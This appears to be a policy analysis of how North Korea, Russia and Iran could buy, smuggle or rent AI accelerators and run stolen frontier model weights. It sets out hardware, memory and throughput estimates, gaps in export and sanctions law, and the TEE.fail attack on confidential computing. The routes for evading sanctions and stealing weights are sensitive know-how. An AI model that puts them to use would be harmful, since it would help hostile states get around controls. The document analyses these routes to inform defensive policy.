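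38 North's later report, *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (February 2026), also has no inventory of hardware. It describes fake job applicants who disguise their faces and voices, hackers who write malicious code with AI, and experiments with military drones. Most of the uses it describes need only an internet connection or a modest computer.

In November 2026 North Korea exhibited what appears to be its first AI chatbot, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). The chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, refuses social and political questions, according to Morales' *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (2026). North Korea presents it as its own work, but its engineers more likely adapted an open-weight model, which can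 take as little as one good graphics card. Training a capable model from scratch would require far more hardware than the papers suggest they have. 38 North notes that North Korean developers have often reused open-source projects with minimal changes.

### Billions in stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea can easily afford better hardware than this. In late October 2026, hackers stole $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and published hundreds of addresses holding the stolen funds (Reddy, 2026, *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*). North Korea may lose some of the money, because American prosecutors obtained a court's permission in November to seize more than $1.2 billion of it (Reddy, 2026, *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft*).

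That leaves up to $5.1 billion. At $260,000 each, the average cost of Shreya's servers, this would buy nearly 20,000 servers with about 157,000 H100s, ten times the middle estimate of Russia's whole stock. North Korea won't spend nearly that much on AI, because the brokers who turn stolen coins into usable money take a share, and the missile and nuclear programs compete for the rest. But 1 percent of the $5.1 billion would buy almost 200 servers with about 1,570 H100s, probably more than Iran has.

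The Binance theft is too recent to explain the hardware North Korea had in 2025, but earlier thefts had already given it money to spend. It stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone, according to cyberwarrior76, yet the INSS was still finding old graphics cards the following June. Either North Korea had trouble buying better ones, or it had other priorities, or it bought some and hid them. A civilian mathematics institute may also get little of the money the state's hackers steal, so its equipment is a bad guide to what military intelligence can buy.

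### Electricity, repairs and staff

Electricity is a serious problem for North Korea in general but a minor one for a few hundred servers. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a study of the country's cyber and AI strategy by a researcher at a South Korean state institute, lists energy among the structural limits on its AI, along with hardware and the lack of data on its closed domestic network. That is surely correct for spreading AI through farms and factories, but 200 eight-accelerator servers need only about 2 megawatts. North Korea generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year by South Korean estimates, or almost 3 gigawatts on average, so these servers would use less than a tenth of 1 percent of that. An unsteady supply could damage them, but batteries and diesel generators would solve that problem, and the leadership already gives favored sites priority for power.

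Repairs would be harder, because each replacement part has to get past the same ban as the original machine. Gaming cards are easier to keep running because they fit in ordinary computers, and secondhand ones are cheap. For data-center servers, the simplest solution would be to buy a few extra and strip them for parts. North Korea could afford the waste, but it would have to get more machines across the border.

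North Korea has people with computer skills. It sends out thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs under false names, and they have got into some of the world's biggest companies (Kim and Reddy, 2026, *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine*). Some look for work at AI companies. 38 North describes one applicant who interviewed with an AI company and heard the same day from about 20 others that had jobs in AI development. The workers gain skills in these jobs that sanctions cannot take away, and some have permission to steal their employers' technology.

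The size of this workforce is a poor guide to how many North Koreans can run a large AI system. The applicant in 38 North's example was copying the interviewer's questions into a language model and reading out the answers. Kimsuky's hackers were reading beginners' tutorials, and their server had none of the programs companies normally use to serve a large model from a data-center machine. Still, running a finished model on a few servers takes only a small team, which North Korea could plausibly draw from Research Center 227. According to the reports that cyberwarrior76 summarizes, military intelligence opened this AI unit in March 2025 with about 90 specialists, including top graduates. Those reports rest mainly on one security company and one news outlet with sources inside the country.

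### Procurement and help from China or Russia

Getting the machines into the country therefore looks like the main limit. No other country faces such a complete ban, and a Chinese trader who sells to Pyongyang risks American sanctions and possibly trouble at home. A trader making a few hundred dollars on a gaming card may not care who the customer is. A $250,000 server weighs over 100 kilograms and attracts more attention. Large Chinese suppliers would also risk losing much more business than a small trader would.

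But the quantities are small compared with China's stock of AI computing power and its trade with North Korea. That stock is about 2 million H100-equivalents, a third of it smuggled, so 1,600 H100s would be less than a tenth of 1 percent. Trade between China and North Korea reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026). Twenty servers at Shreya's price would have added less than 2 percent to that month's trade. North Korea would need only a willing seller and inattentive customs officers to get them, not Beijing's approval. Its front companies might also avoid the border by renting machines abroad.

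The Chinese government could supply far more accelerators than smugglers can. Xi Jinping visited North Korea in June 2026 and agreed to closer cooperation across several sectors, but there is no public evidence that the agreement covered accelerators. China's own companies are short of accelerators, and an official delivery would openly break the UN ban.

Russia has fewer chips to spare but perhaps a stronger motive. North Korea has sent it shells, missiles and soldiers for the war in Ukraine. In a treaty signed in June 2024, the two countries agreed to cooperate in science and technology, including AI, as NK Insider notes. Russia has already shared military technology. North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian upgrades made them more accurate, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026). Twenty servers with eight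 accelerators each would be about 1 percent of Russia's stock on the middle estimate, and they could travel by rail across the countries' short border.

No published source shows that Russia has sent any. But a shipment that both governments wanted to keep secret would leave no open export records like the ones that exposed Shreya.

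## Can a sanctioned state rent the computing power it cannot import?

A sanctioned state can probably rent a few AI servers abroad through an intermediary, but it would struggle to hide thousands. No known published investigation has caught Russia, Iran or North Korea renting accelerators, but hackers working for each of the three have rented ordinary servers, and Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips that they can't import. American export controls barely restricted such rentals until a new rule in November 2026, which applies only to customers who use the equivalent of about 95 eight-accelerator servers or more.

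### How renting works

A cloud provider keeps servers in its own data centers and sells time on them, usually by the hour. The customer opens an account and picks a type of machine, and the provider's software assigns one within minutes. The customer then uploads programs and data over the internet, runs the programs and downloads the results. The accelerator stays in the data center, so it never passes through customs, and the provider handles power and repairs.

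Language models suit this arrangement because once the model is on the rented server, only text has to travel back and forth. Copying the 500-gigabyte model described earlier to the server takes a little over an hour at one gigabit per second.

Renting also costs less at the start. In recent years an H100 has commonly rented for about $3 an hour, so an eight-accelerator server costs about $210,000 for a year of continuous use, while Shreya's servers sold for $260,000 on average. But the provider can end the service at any time, and the customer loses access whenever the connection fails.

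### What American export law covers

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands, and a rented chip does neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data center could therefore buy H100s lawfully and rent them to a company in a country to which it could not have shipped them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses on such rentals. However, remote access to controlled technology, as opposed to computing power alone, could already count as an export, and Americans already needed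 a license to support certain activities abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a license before shipping advanced accelerators to any foreign data center that it knows will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bureau will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy of denying applications to ship the same chips to Russia.

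The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator needs a license if it later starts serving such customers on a significant scale, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving them on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

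"Significant" means more than 12 million on the performance score that the United States uses for its chip controls on China. An H100 scores 15,832, so the license requirement begins at about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-accelerator servers. That is about 5 percent of Russia's stock on the middle estimate and probably about as much computing power as Iran has. The bureau writes that it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models. Its threshold makes sense for training, which takes thousands of accelerators, but one server can hold a copy of a 500-billion-weight model, so a customer could run dozens of copies while staying well below the limit.

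The rule adds up the computing power that a customer uses across data centers that share their workload over a network. It also covers indirect access, such as a front company in Dubai renting for a Russian bank, but only if the operator knows, or has good reason to know, whom the front company serves. The bureau therefore requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

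The rule's legal basis may be vulnerable. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, but does not mention remote use. The bureau therefore based its requirement on the chips and where they go, and treats a later change of customer as a kind of transfer. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier data center deals "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may still change it.

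### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access directly, issue licenses for it and penalize violations. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item in another location through a network. It doesn't specify which countries, chips or amounts of computing power to restrict, so the bureau would have to write further rules.

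The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The sponsors used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

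After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate's banking committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). At the end of July, Freshfields still listed it as awaiting a Senate vote and thought Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. On 12 November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described it as having passed the House. IAPS, a policy institute that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

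### Sanctions on services

For Iran and North Korea, sanctions matter more than export controls because they cover services and apply to transactions of any size. An American company that rents a single accelerator to an Iranian ministry for an hour breaks the embargo. The Iran embargo also binds foreign companies that Americans own or control, so an American cloud company can't serve Iran through a subsidiary in Dublin. The Treasury exempts many services that help ordinary Iranians communicate online, including some cloud services, but the exemption mostly excludes the government. Under either embargo, the Treasury can fine a provider that didn't know who its customer was.

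American rules on services for Russia have larger gaps. Since September 2024 the Treasury has barred Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design. The same order bars IT support and cloud services for software used to manage businesses or to design and manufacture products. It doesn't clearly cover renting out a bare accelerator. Sberbank and VTB can't rent from an American provider because the Treasury has blocked both banks. A Russian start-up that isn't on a sanctions list might find a lawful way to rent, though Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers in March 2022.

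The EU has a more specific ban for Russia in its 19th sanctions package, adopted in October 2025. The package prohibits supplying the Russian government and companies established in Russia with high-performance computing services, or with AI services that give them access to models or to platforms for training and running models. Nebius, the Dutch company led by Yandex's founder, therefore can't rent its accelerators to Yandex's former Russian business. The EU has also banned computer services for North Korea since 2017. It seems to have no comparable general ban for Iran, although its restored sanctions forbid technical assistance connected with dual-use goods.

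UN sanctions are less clear about renting. The ban on sending machinery to North Korea doesn't obviously apply to a server that stays in Singapore. 38 North points to an earlier UN resolution that forbids transfers of goods or technology that could strengthen North Korea's military. A government could choose to read that resolution broadly enough to include rented computing.

| Customer | American provider | EU provider | Provider elsewhere with American chips |
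|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Banned for sanctioned customers; bans on some IT services for everyone else | Computing and AI services banned for the state and companies | License needed above about 758 H100s |
| Iran | Banned, apart mainly from personal communication | No general ban on computing services | Banned if Americans control the provider; otherwise as for Russia |
| North Korea | Banned | Computer services banned | As for Russia, with possible UN restrictions |

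Smaller rentals from independent providers in Asia and the Gulf are therefore the largest gap. A provider would still risk secondary sanctions for serving Iran, North Korea or a blocked Russian bank, but the US government would first have to find out about the deal.

### What the three states are known to have rented

The best evidence that all three states use rented computers concerns ordinary servers for hacking. In 2023 the American security company Halcyon reported that Cloudzy, a small hosting company, had supplied servers to hacking groups linked to the governments of Iran, North Korea, Russia and several other countries. Cloudzy was registered in the United States, but Halcyon concluded that its staff worked in Tehran. Cloudzy leased much of its capacity from larger providers and resold it. Its chief executive told Reuters that the company couldn't be held responsible for its clients,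 and that he thought only about 2 percent of them were malicious.

The Cloudzy case involved a front company, a reseller and a small provider, and customers from all three states. But a server that controls infected computers needs very little processing power, and Halcyon didn't report that Cloudzy had supplied any accelerators.

Resellers have also led large companies to break sanctions without noticing. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft sold software and related services that reached sanctioned customers, mostly blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea, but also some in Iran, Cuba and Syria. It sold much of this through partners and often lacked full information about the final customers. Microsoft reported the sales itself and paid about $3 million in 2023 to settle with the Treasury.

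The clearest examples of renting accelerators come from China. Reuters found in 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 to use Nvidia A100s and H100s on Amazon's cloud through a Chinese intermediary. American law allowed this, so the university had no reason to hide the purchase and published it in its procurement records. A Russian or Iranian buyer could use the same kind of intermediary but would have more reason to hide the purchase, and Amazon would have more reason to refuse.

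The security company Mandiant reported in 2023 that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky probably used stolen cryptocurrency to rent machines that mine new coins, which have no traceable link to a theft. Mining machines can't run AI models. But if Mandiant is right, Kimsuky already knew how to rent machines anonymously before it experimented with language models on its own server.

North Korean hackers have also taken over other people's cloud accounts. In the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they used a software developer's stolen login session to get into an Amazon cloud account. They wanted the cryptocurrency rather than the computing power. Ordinary criminals often use hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, so a model could be run the same way, but rarely for long, because the owner would probably notice the bill. One eight-accelerator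 server adds more than $550 a day.

Two other routes are plausible, but no public case connects either to accelerators rented for Russia, Iran or North Korea. North Korea's IT workers abroad could open cloud accounts under the false names they already use to get jobs. A sanctioned state could also rent spare graphics cards from small firms and private owners through online marketplaces, some of which accept cryptocurrency.

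Chinese providers face fewer political obstacles to serving Russia, but they have little spare computing power. International Business Times, relaying a Reuters report, says that a major Chinese cloud provider has discussed reserving Nvidia capacity abroad and that smaller Chinese AI laboratories are considering deals in Southeast Asia. Providers in the Gulf have more chips on order, but they could lose access to American hardware. Putin's decree allowing Russian companies to use foreign data centers indicates that they want foreign computing power, but not that any of them has found a supplier.

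38 North's January 2024 study warned that renting out computing power could undermine sanctions designed mainly for physical goods, but it did not claim that any provider had a North Korean customer. It noted that Google, Microsoft and other companies rent out machines for AI work, including ones with A100s and H100s. It also noted that adapting an existing model takes much less data and computing power than training one from scratch, so even a small rental could be useful. The study recommended that governments talk to cloud companies about the risk and about better screening of new customers.

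### What a provider can see

Cloud providers know less about a small customer than a bank does. They usually have a name, an email address, a payment method and an IP address, each of which can point to the wrong person. The card may belong to a front company, and the customer may connect through a computer in another country. A provider that sells through a reseller may see only the reseller.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as a 2021 executive order had told it to do (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The rule would also bind the providers' foreign resellers, and would require providers to report when foreigners train large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI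 laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked a 2023 executive order that the proposal also relied on. There is no sign that the department has made the rule final.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, takes a milder approach. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so, which suggests that some providers now hesitate to report customers they suspect.

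Providers can learn more from how customers use their machines. They measure how many accelerators each customer has, how busy these are, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Training usually keeps a large group of accelerators running close to full capacity for days or weeks, with heavy, regular traffic among them. The load from inference tends to rise and fall with the number of requests. A provider can see these patterns without reading the customer's files, but the patterns don't show who the customer is or which model is running, so a Russian ministry summarizing documents would look much like an insurance company doing the same.

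The size of the order makes the biggest difference. A customer who wants a thousand servers, with 8,000 accelerators in total, would pay about $210 million a year at $3 an hour per accelerator. Providers don't rent out that much hardware through a website. They negotiate a contract, check that the customer can pay and often assign engineers to the project. Even a careless provider would want to know how a year-old trading company planned to use so many accelerators, and since November it has also had a legal duty to ask.

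A customer can often rent two servers without speaking to anyone. At a provider with 100,000 accelerators, two servers hold less than 0.02 percent of the total, and thousands of legitimate start-ups rent similar amounts. The provider could check all these customers as a bank does, but that would cost money and drive some of them to less demanding competitors. Renting is therefore a poor way for a sanctioned state to train its own frontier model but a fairly good way to run a finished one, if the state is willing to keep the model on a foreign company's servers.

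### Stolen weights on someone else's machine

To run a stolen model on a rented server, the thief has to copy the weights onto hardware that someone else controls. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in transit and on disk, but the server has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model. An administrator with full control of the machine can then copy the weights and read the questions and answers. For an intelligence service, the questions and answers may be more sensitive than the model itself, because they show what the service is working on.

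An American or European provider that recognized a stolen model on its servers would presumably tell its government and the developer, which might not have known of the theft, and investigators would have an account to trace. A Chinese provider might quietly keep a copy. Russia would then have given China a frontier model for nothing, perhaps after an expensive intelligence operation. In either case the thief would still have its own copy and could start again on another server, so exposure would harm it more than losing access to the first one.

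Most providers would probably not recognize a stolen model, because they don't routinely look inside customers' machines, and from the outside it resembles an open-weight model of the same size. A developer could give providers a digital fingerprint of its files to search for, but even a small change to a file alters the usual kind of fingerprint. Providers would be more likely to suspect the customer than the files. American export law adds little protection because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally removed a control category for model weights that had never been enforced. Theft and trade-secret laws still apply in many countries.

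Confidential computing reduces the risk that the host copies the weights. Its processors keep a customer's part of the memory encrypted or sealed off, even from the administrator. Nvidia has offered it on data-center accelerators since the H100. Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, the customer requests proof that the machine's protection is switched on. The processor and the accelerator each return a digital signature made with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the signatures are valid, the customer sends the decryption key, and the weights become readable only inside the protected area.

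This makes it much harder for an ordinary host to copy the weights or recognize the model. It doesn't hide the account, the payment, the number of accelerators or the amount of traffic, and the host can still turn the machine off. Many small providers don't offer it. The customer also has to trust the manufacturers that vouch for the chips. For Nvidia hardware, these are normally American companies, which can withdraw their approval.

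The protection is also weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that the processor uses to prove it is secure, and could then make an unprotected machine with an Nvidia accelerator look like a protected one. A customer fooled this way would send the host the key that decrypts the weights. The attack takes skill and physical access, so a small reseller that leases its servers from someone else is unlikely to manage it, but a large Chinese provider working with its country's intelligence services probably could.

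## How much hardware does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

A state with stolen weights could run one copy of a model as large as the biggest open-weight models on about four servers with eight H100s each, which together cost about $1 million at Shreya's prices. The 1,111 servers that Shreya shipped to Russia could hold nearly 300 such copies. The number of people or programs those copies could serve at once is much less certain. It could plausibly be anywhere from about a thousand to more than a hundred thousand, depending on the model's design, the software and the links between the machines.

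### The memory formula

Developers call the individual numbers in a model's weights its parameters. The accelerator memory that a running model needs is roughly:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + memory for the conversations in progress

The first term is the same regardless of the number of users. A parameter takes up two bytes in the 16-bit format common in training, one byte in an 8-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit format. The second term grows with use, because the model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes in a conversation. This saves it from reprocessing the whole text before writing the next token.

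Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). At one byte each, they take 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs two servers, which leaves 280 gigabytes for conversations. At half a byte each, the parameters take 500 gigabytes and should fit on one server.

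In practice, the 4-bit version barely fits on one server. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing center Discoverer to running a Chinese model of about this size, lists 594 gigabytes for the 4-bit file and about 640 gigabytes of memory to run it, which is all the server has. The estimate of two servers for the 8-bit version is also a little optimistic. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* recommends at least 16 H200s or H20s, both of which have more memory than the H100. Two H100 servers could probably still run the model, but with fewer or shorter conversations.

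### Guessing the size

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the most useful stand-in is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released with open weights on 27 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In Moonshot's own tests, reported on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, it performed close to the leading closed models of that month. On the programming test DeepSWE, for example, it scored 67.5, against 70 for Claude Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

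A closed model of similar ability could still be much larger or smaller. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out a fact like the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it has to store it, which takes parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models of known size. An early version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, figures that *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* quotes and disputes. The current version gives only ranges, which extend about threefold in either direction. Estimates based on prices and response speeds are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

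These methods can give very different sizes for the same model. Li's early version gave 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, while Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated about 200 billion. Epoch's article also estimated that the leading models of 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, so newer models can be smaller than older ones. A range of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters therefore seems reasonable for a frontier model today.

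### How many copies fit

Two corrections make the formula more realistic. A 4-bit file is about 11 percent larger than half a byte per parameter implies. By that formula, Kimi K3's file would be 1,400 gigabytes, but it is 1,561 because each block of 32 parameters shares an extra scaling number and some parts of the model stay in a larger format. Running the model also takes memory for conversations and software. The cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) suggests about 2,000 gigabytes for running Kimi K3 with real traffic, or 1.28 times the file size. This is a rule of thumb from a company blog, but it agrees with the other deployments well enough to use here.

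| Parameters | Bytes each | Size of weights | Eight-H100 servers per copy | Copies on 1,111 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 555 |
| 1 trillion | ½ | 560 GB | 2 (1 at the limit) | 555 (1,111) |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | ½ | 1,561 GB | 4 | 277 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | 10 | 111 |
| 5 trillion | ½ | 2,790 GB | 6 | 185 |
| 10 trillion | 1 | 10,000 GB | 20 | 55 |
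| 10 trillion | ½ | 5,580 GB | 12 | 92 |

The weights of the 5-trillion-parameter model would fit on eight servers at one byte each, but with only 120 gigabytes to spare for conversations.

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) provides a practical test of the Kimi K3 row. It describes how the cloud provider ran the model on four servers with eight H100s each, the day after the model's release. Three servers would have had enough memory for the file, but the usual way of dividing a model gives each accelerator an equal share of every layer. Kimi K3 can be divided this way only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 accelerators, and three servers have 24. A stolen model might have a similar restriction, so a copy that would fit in the memory of ten servers could need sixteen.

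The four servers had little room for conversations. Hyperstack's software reserved space for 140,352 tokens in total and accepted up to 49 requests at once. At full load, that left an average of under 2,900 tokens per request, or a few pages of text. The stated limit was a million tokens per conversation, but the server couldn't have held even one that long. About 10 gigabytes of memory per accelerator remained free, enough to almost quadruple the space.

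Other companies recommend far more hardware per copy. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* recipe specifies 32 H200s, which have nearly twice the memory of 32 H100s, and Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page by a semiconductor research firm. At 64 accelerators per copy, Shreya's servers would hold 138 copies. But Moonshot's advice is for companies that want to serve many customers cheaply, and a thief could run the model on fewer accelerators.

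If the US Treasury's lower valuation is right and Shreya sent only about 77 servers, those servers would hold 19 copies of Kimi K3. Iran's estimated 360 to 900 accelerators would hold 11 to 28 copies if they were all H100s in eight-accelerator servers.

H100-equivalents are a poor guide to how many copies of a model a group of chips can hold, because they ignore memory. An A100 counts as a third of an H100 but has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so Russia's prewar A100s might hold up to three times as many copies as you would expect from their rating. Sixteen of Huawei's Ascend 950s could hold Kimi K3, so a shipment of 10,000 could hold 625 copies, more than twice as many as all of Shreya's servers could. Yicai reports that Moonshot tested the model on other manufacturers' chips as well as Nvidia's.

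### What compression costs

If the stolen file is in a 16-bit format, the thief can shrink it by rounding every parameter to a coarser value. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding introduces small errors throughout the model, though they partly cancel out. Going from 16 to 8 bits usually reduces quality very little, and careful rounding to 4 bits reduces it somewhat more. According to research that Li cites, statistical tests of a model's answers fail to detect compression about half the time.

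Developers can avoid most of the quality loss from compression by training the model to work with coarse numbers. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, so its 4-bit file is the intended version of the model. If American developers do the same, a thief would get a compact file that works well but could gain little by compressing it further.

Quality tends to fall quickly below 4 bits per parameter. Yotta Labs answers "Mostly no" when asking whether Kimi K3 can be made any smaller. Studies of how models store facts suggest one reason. Li cites estimates of 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If the higher estimate is right, a model compressed to 2 bits per parameter has to lose facts. Two-bit storage would roughly halve the number of servers the thief needs, but it would also make the stolen model worse.

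### From copies to work

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the accelerators have to read the parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, therefore sets a limit on speed:

top speed for one user = combined memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Each H100 in Hyperstack's setup was a version that can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so the 32 together can read about 64,000 gigabytes a second. If they had to read Kimi K3's whole 1,561-gigabyte file for every token, they could generate at most about 41 tokens a second.

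Kimi K3 reads far less than that because it is a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model. Most of its parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and a small router program picks 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total, are used for each token. At half a byte each, they come to about 52 gigabytes, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Sparsity does not reduce the memory needed, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older sparse model that does about as much computation as a model with 13 billion parameters but has to keep all 47 billion loaded, since the next token may need any of them.

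An accelerator serving only one user spends much more time reading parameters than calculating with them. Operators therefore batch requests, which means processing many users' requests together. The accelerator reads a parameter once and uses it for the next token of every conversation in the batch. As the batch grows, total output rises steeply while each user's speed falls only gradually, until the chips reach their maximum calculating speed or run out of memory for conversations.

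Sparse models need especially large batches. With 56 conversations in a batch, each of Kimi K3's 896 experts handles one token on average, so the accelerators read most of the experts and get little use out of each. A batch of thousands of conversations makes much better use of each expert. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* explains that DeepSeek spreads its experts over many servers for this reason. Each accelerator keeps a few experts and receives the tokens that need them from the whole group.

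### A ceiling from DeepSeek's own servers

In March 2025 DeepSeek published a day's operating figures for its V3 and R1 models, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. They are a good guide to what a very skilled team can get out of hardware like Shreya's. DeepSeek used servers with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. A server generating answers produced about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, which implies about 700 simultaneous conversations per server.

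DeepSeek's servers processed 608 billion tokens of users' questions and documents that day and generated 168 billion tokens of answers. At the published rates, processing the input took the equivalent of 95 servers and generating the answers took 131, so only 58 percent of the servers were producing answers. If Russia ran Shreya's 1,111 servers as efficiently with the same mix of work, it could serve about 450,000 conversations at once.

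That figure is for a model with 685 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many active parameters, which would reduce the ceiling to about 160,000 if the work per token grows in proportion. For a 10-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters as Kimi K3, the ceiling would be about 45,000. An AI agent that works without pause uses about as much server capacity as one of these conversations, so the same figures are rough ceilings on the number of agents.

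Real output would be lower, and a major reason is that long conversations use more memory. DeepSeek's conversations averaged 4,989 tokens. An agent that keeps 100,000 tokens of code and notes in context needs about 20 times as much conversation memory, so if memory is the limit, hardware that could handle 160,000 conversations could run only about 8,000 such agents. Newer designs recover some of the lost capacity. At a million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro needs a tenth of the conversation memory of an earlier DeepSeek model, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

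Giving each user faster responses also takes more hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measured 74 tokens a second per accelerator, counting both input and output, when each user received 50 tokens a second. The test used about eight input tokens for each output token, so an eight-H100 server produced only about 66 output tokens a second, enough for little more than one user. All of Shreya's servers together would serve about 1,500 users. SemiAnalysis reached 1,376 tokens a second per accelerator in its highest-throughput setup, so an operator willing to accept slower answers can process nearly 19 times as many tokens on the same machines.

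Software can make an even bigger difference. After DeepSeek released V4, engineers made it run more than 100 times faster on the same AMD accelerators within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. Open-weight models get this help because chip companies and volunteers want them to run well, but a stolen model would not get it. If the stolen model's design differs from published ones and the thief didn't also steal the developer's software for running it, the thief's engineers would have to write their own, and their first version might be very slow.

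Smaller losses also add up. Machines fail, demand drops at night, and much of the output from models that reason before answering is text the user may never read. When Hyperstack asked Kimi K3 to identify itself in one sentence, 109 of the 135 tokens it generated were reasoning.

### Why links matter more than the number of cards

Hyperstack's run on 32 H100s produced 5.8 tokens a second for one user, less than half a percent of the limit set by memory bandwidth. With four users at once, each received 3.5 tokens a second, for a total of 14. If Russia ran 277 copies at this efficiency, with four users on each, it would serve about 1,100 people at once at roughly reading speed.

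The accelerators spent little of their time reading parameters. At 64,000 gigabytes a second, reading 52 gigabytes takes less than a millisecond, but each token took about 172. When engineers divide every layer among all the accelerators, each one calculates part of the result, and they must combine their parts before the next step can begin. This exchange normally happens about twice per layer, so Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, needs nearly 190 exchanges per token. If each exchange takes a little under a millisecond, the exchanges alone account for the 172 milliseconds. Doubling the number of accelerators would save less than half a millisecond of reading time per token and could make the exchanges slower.

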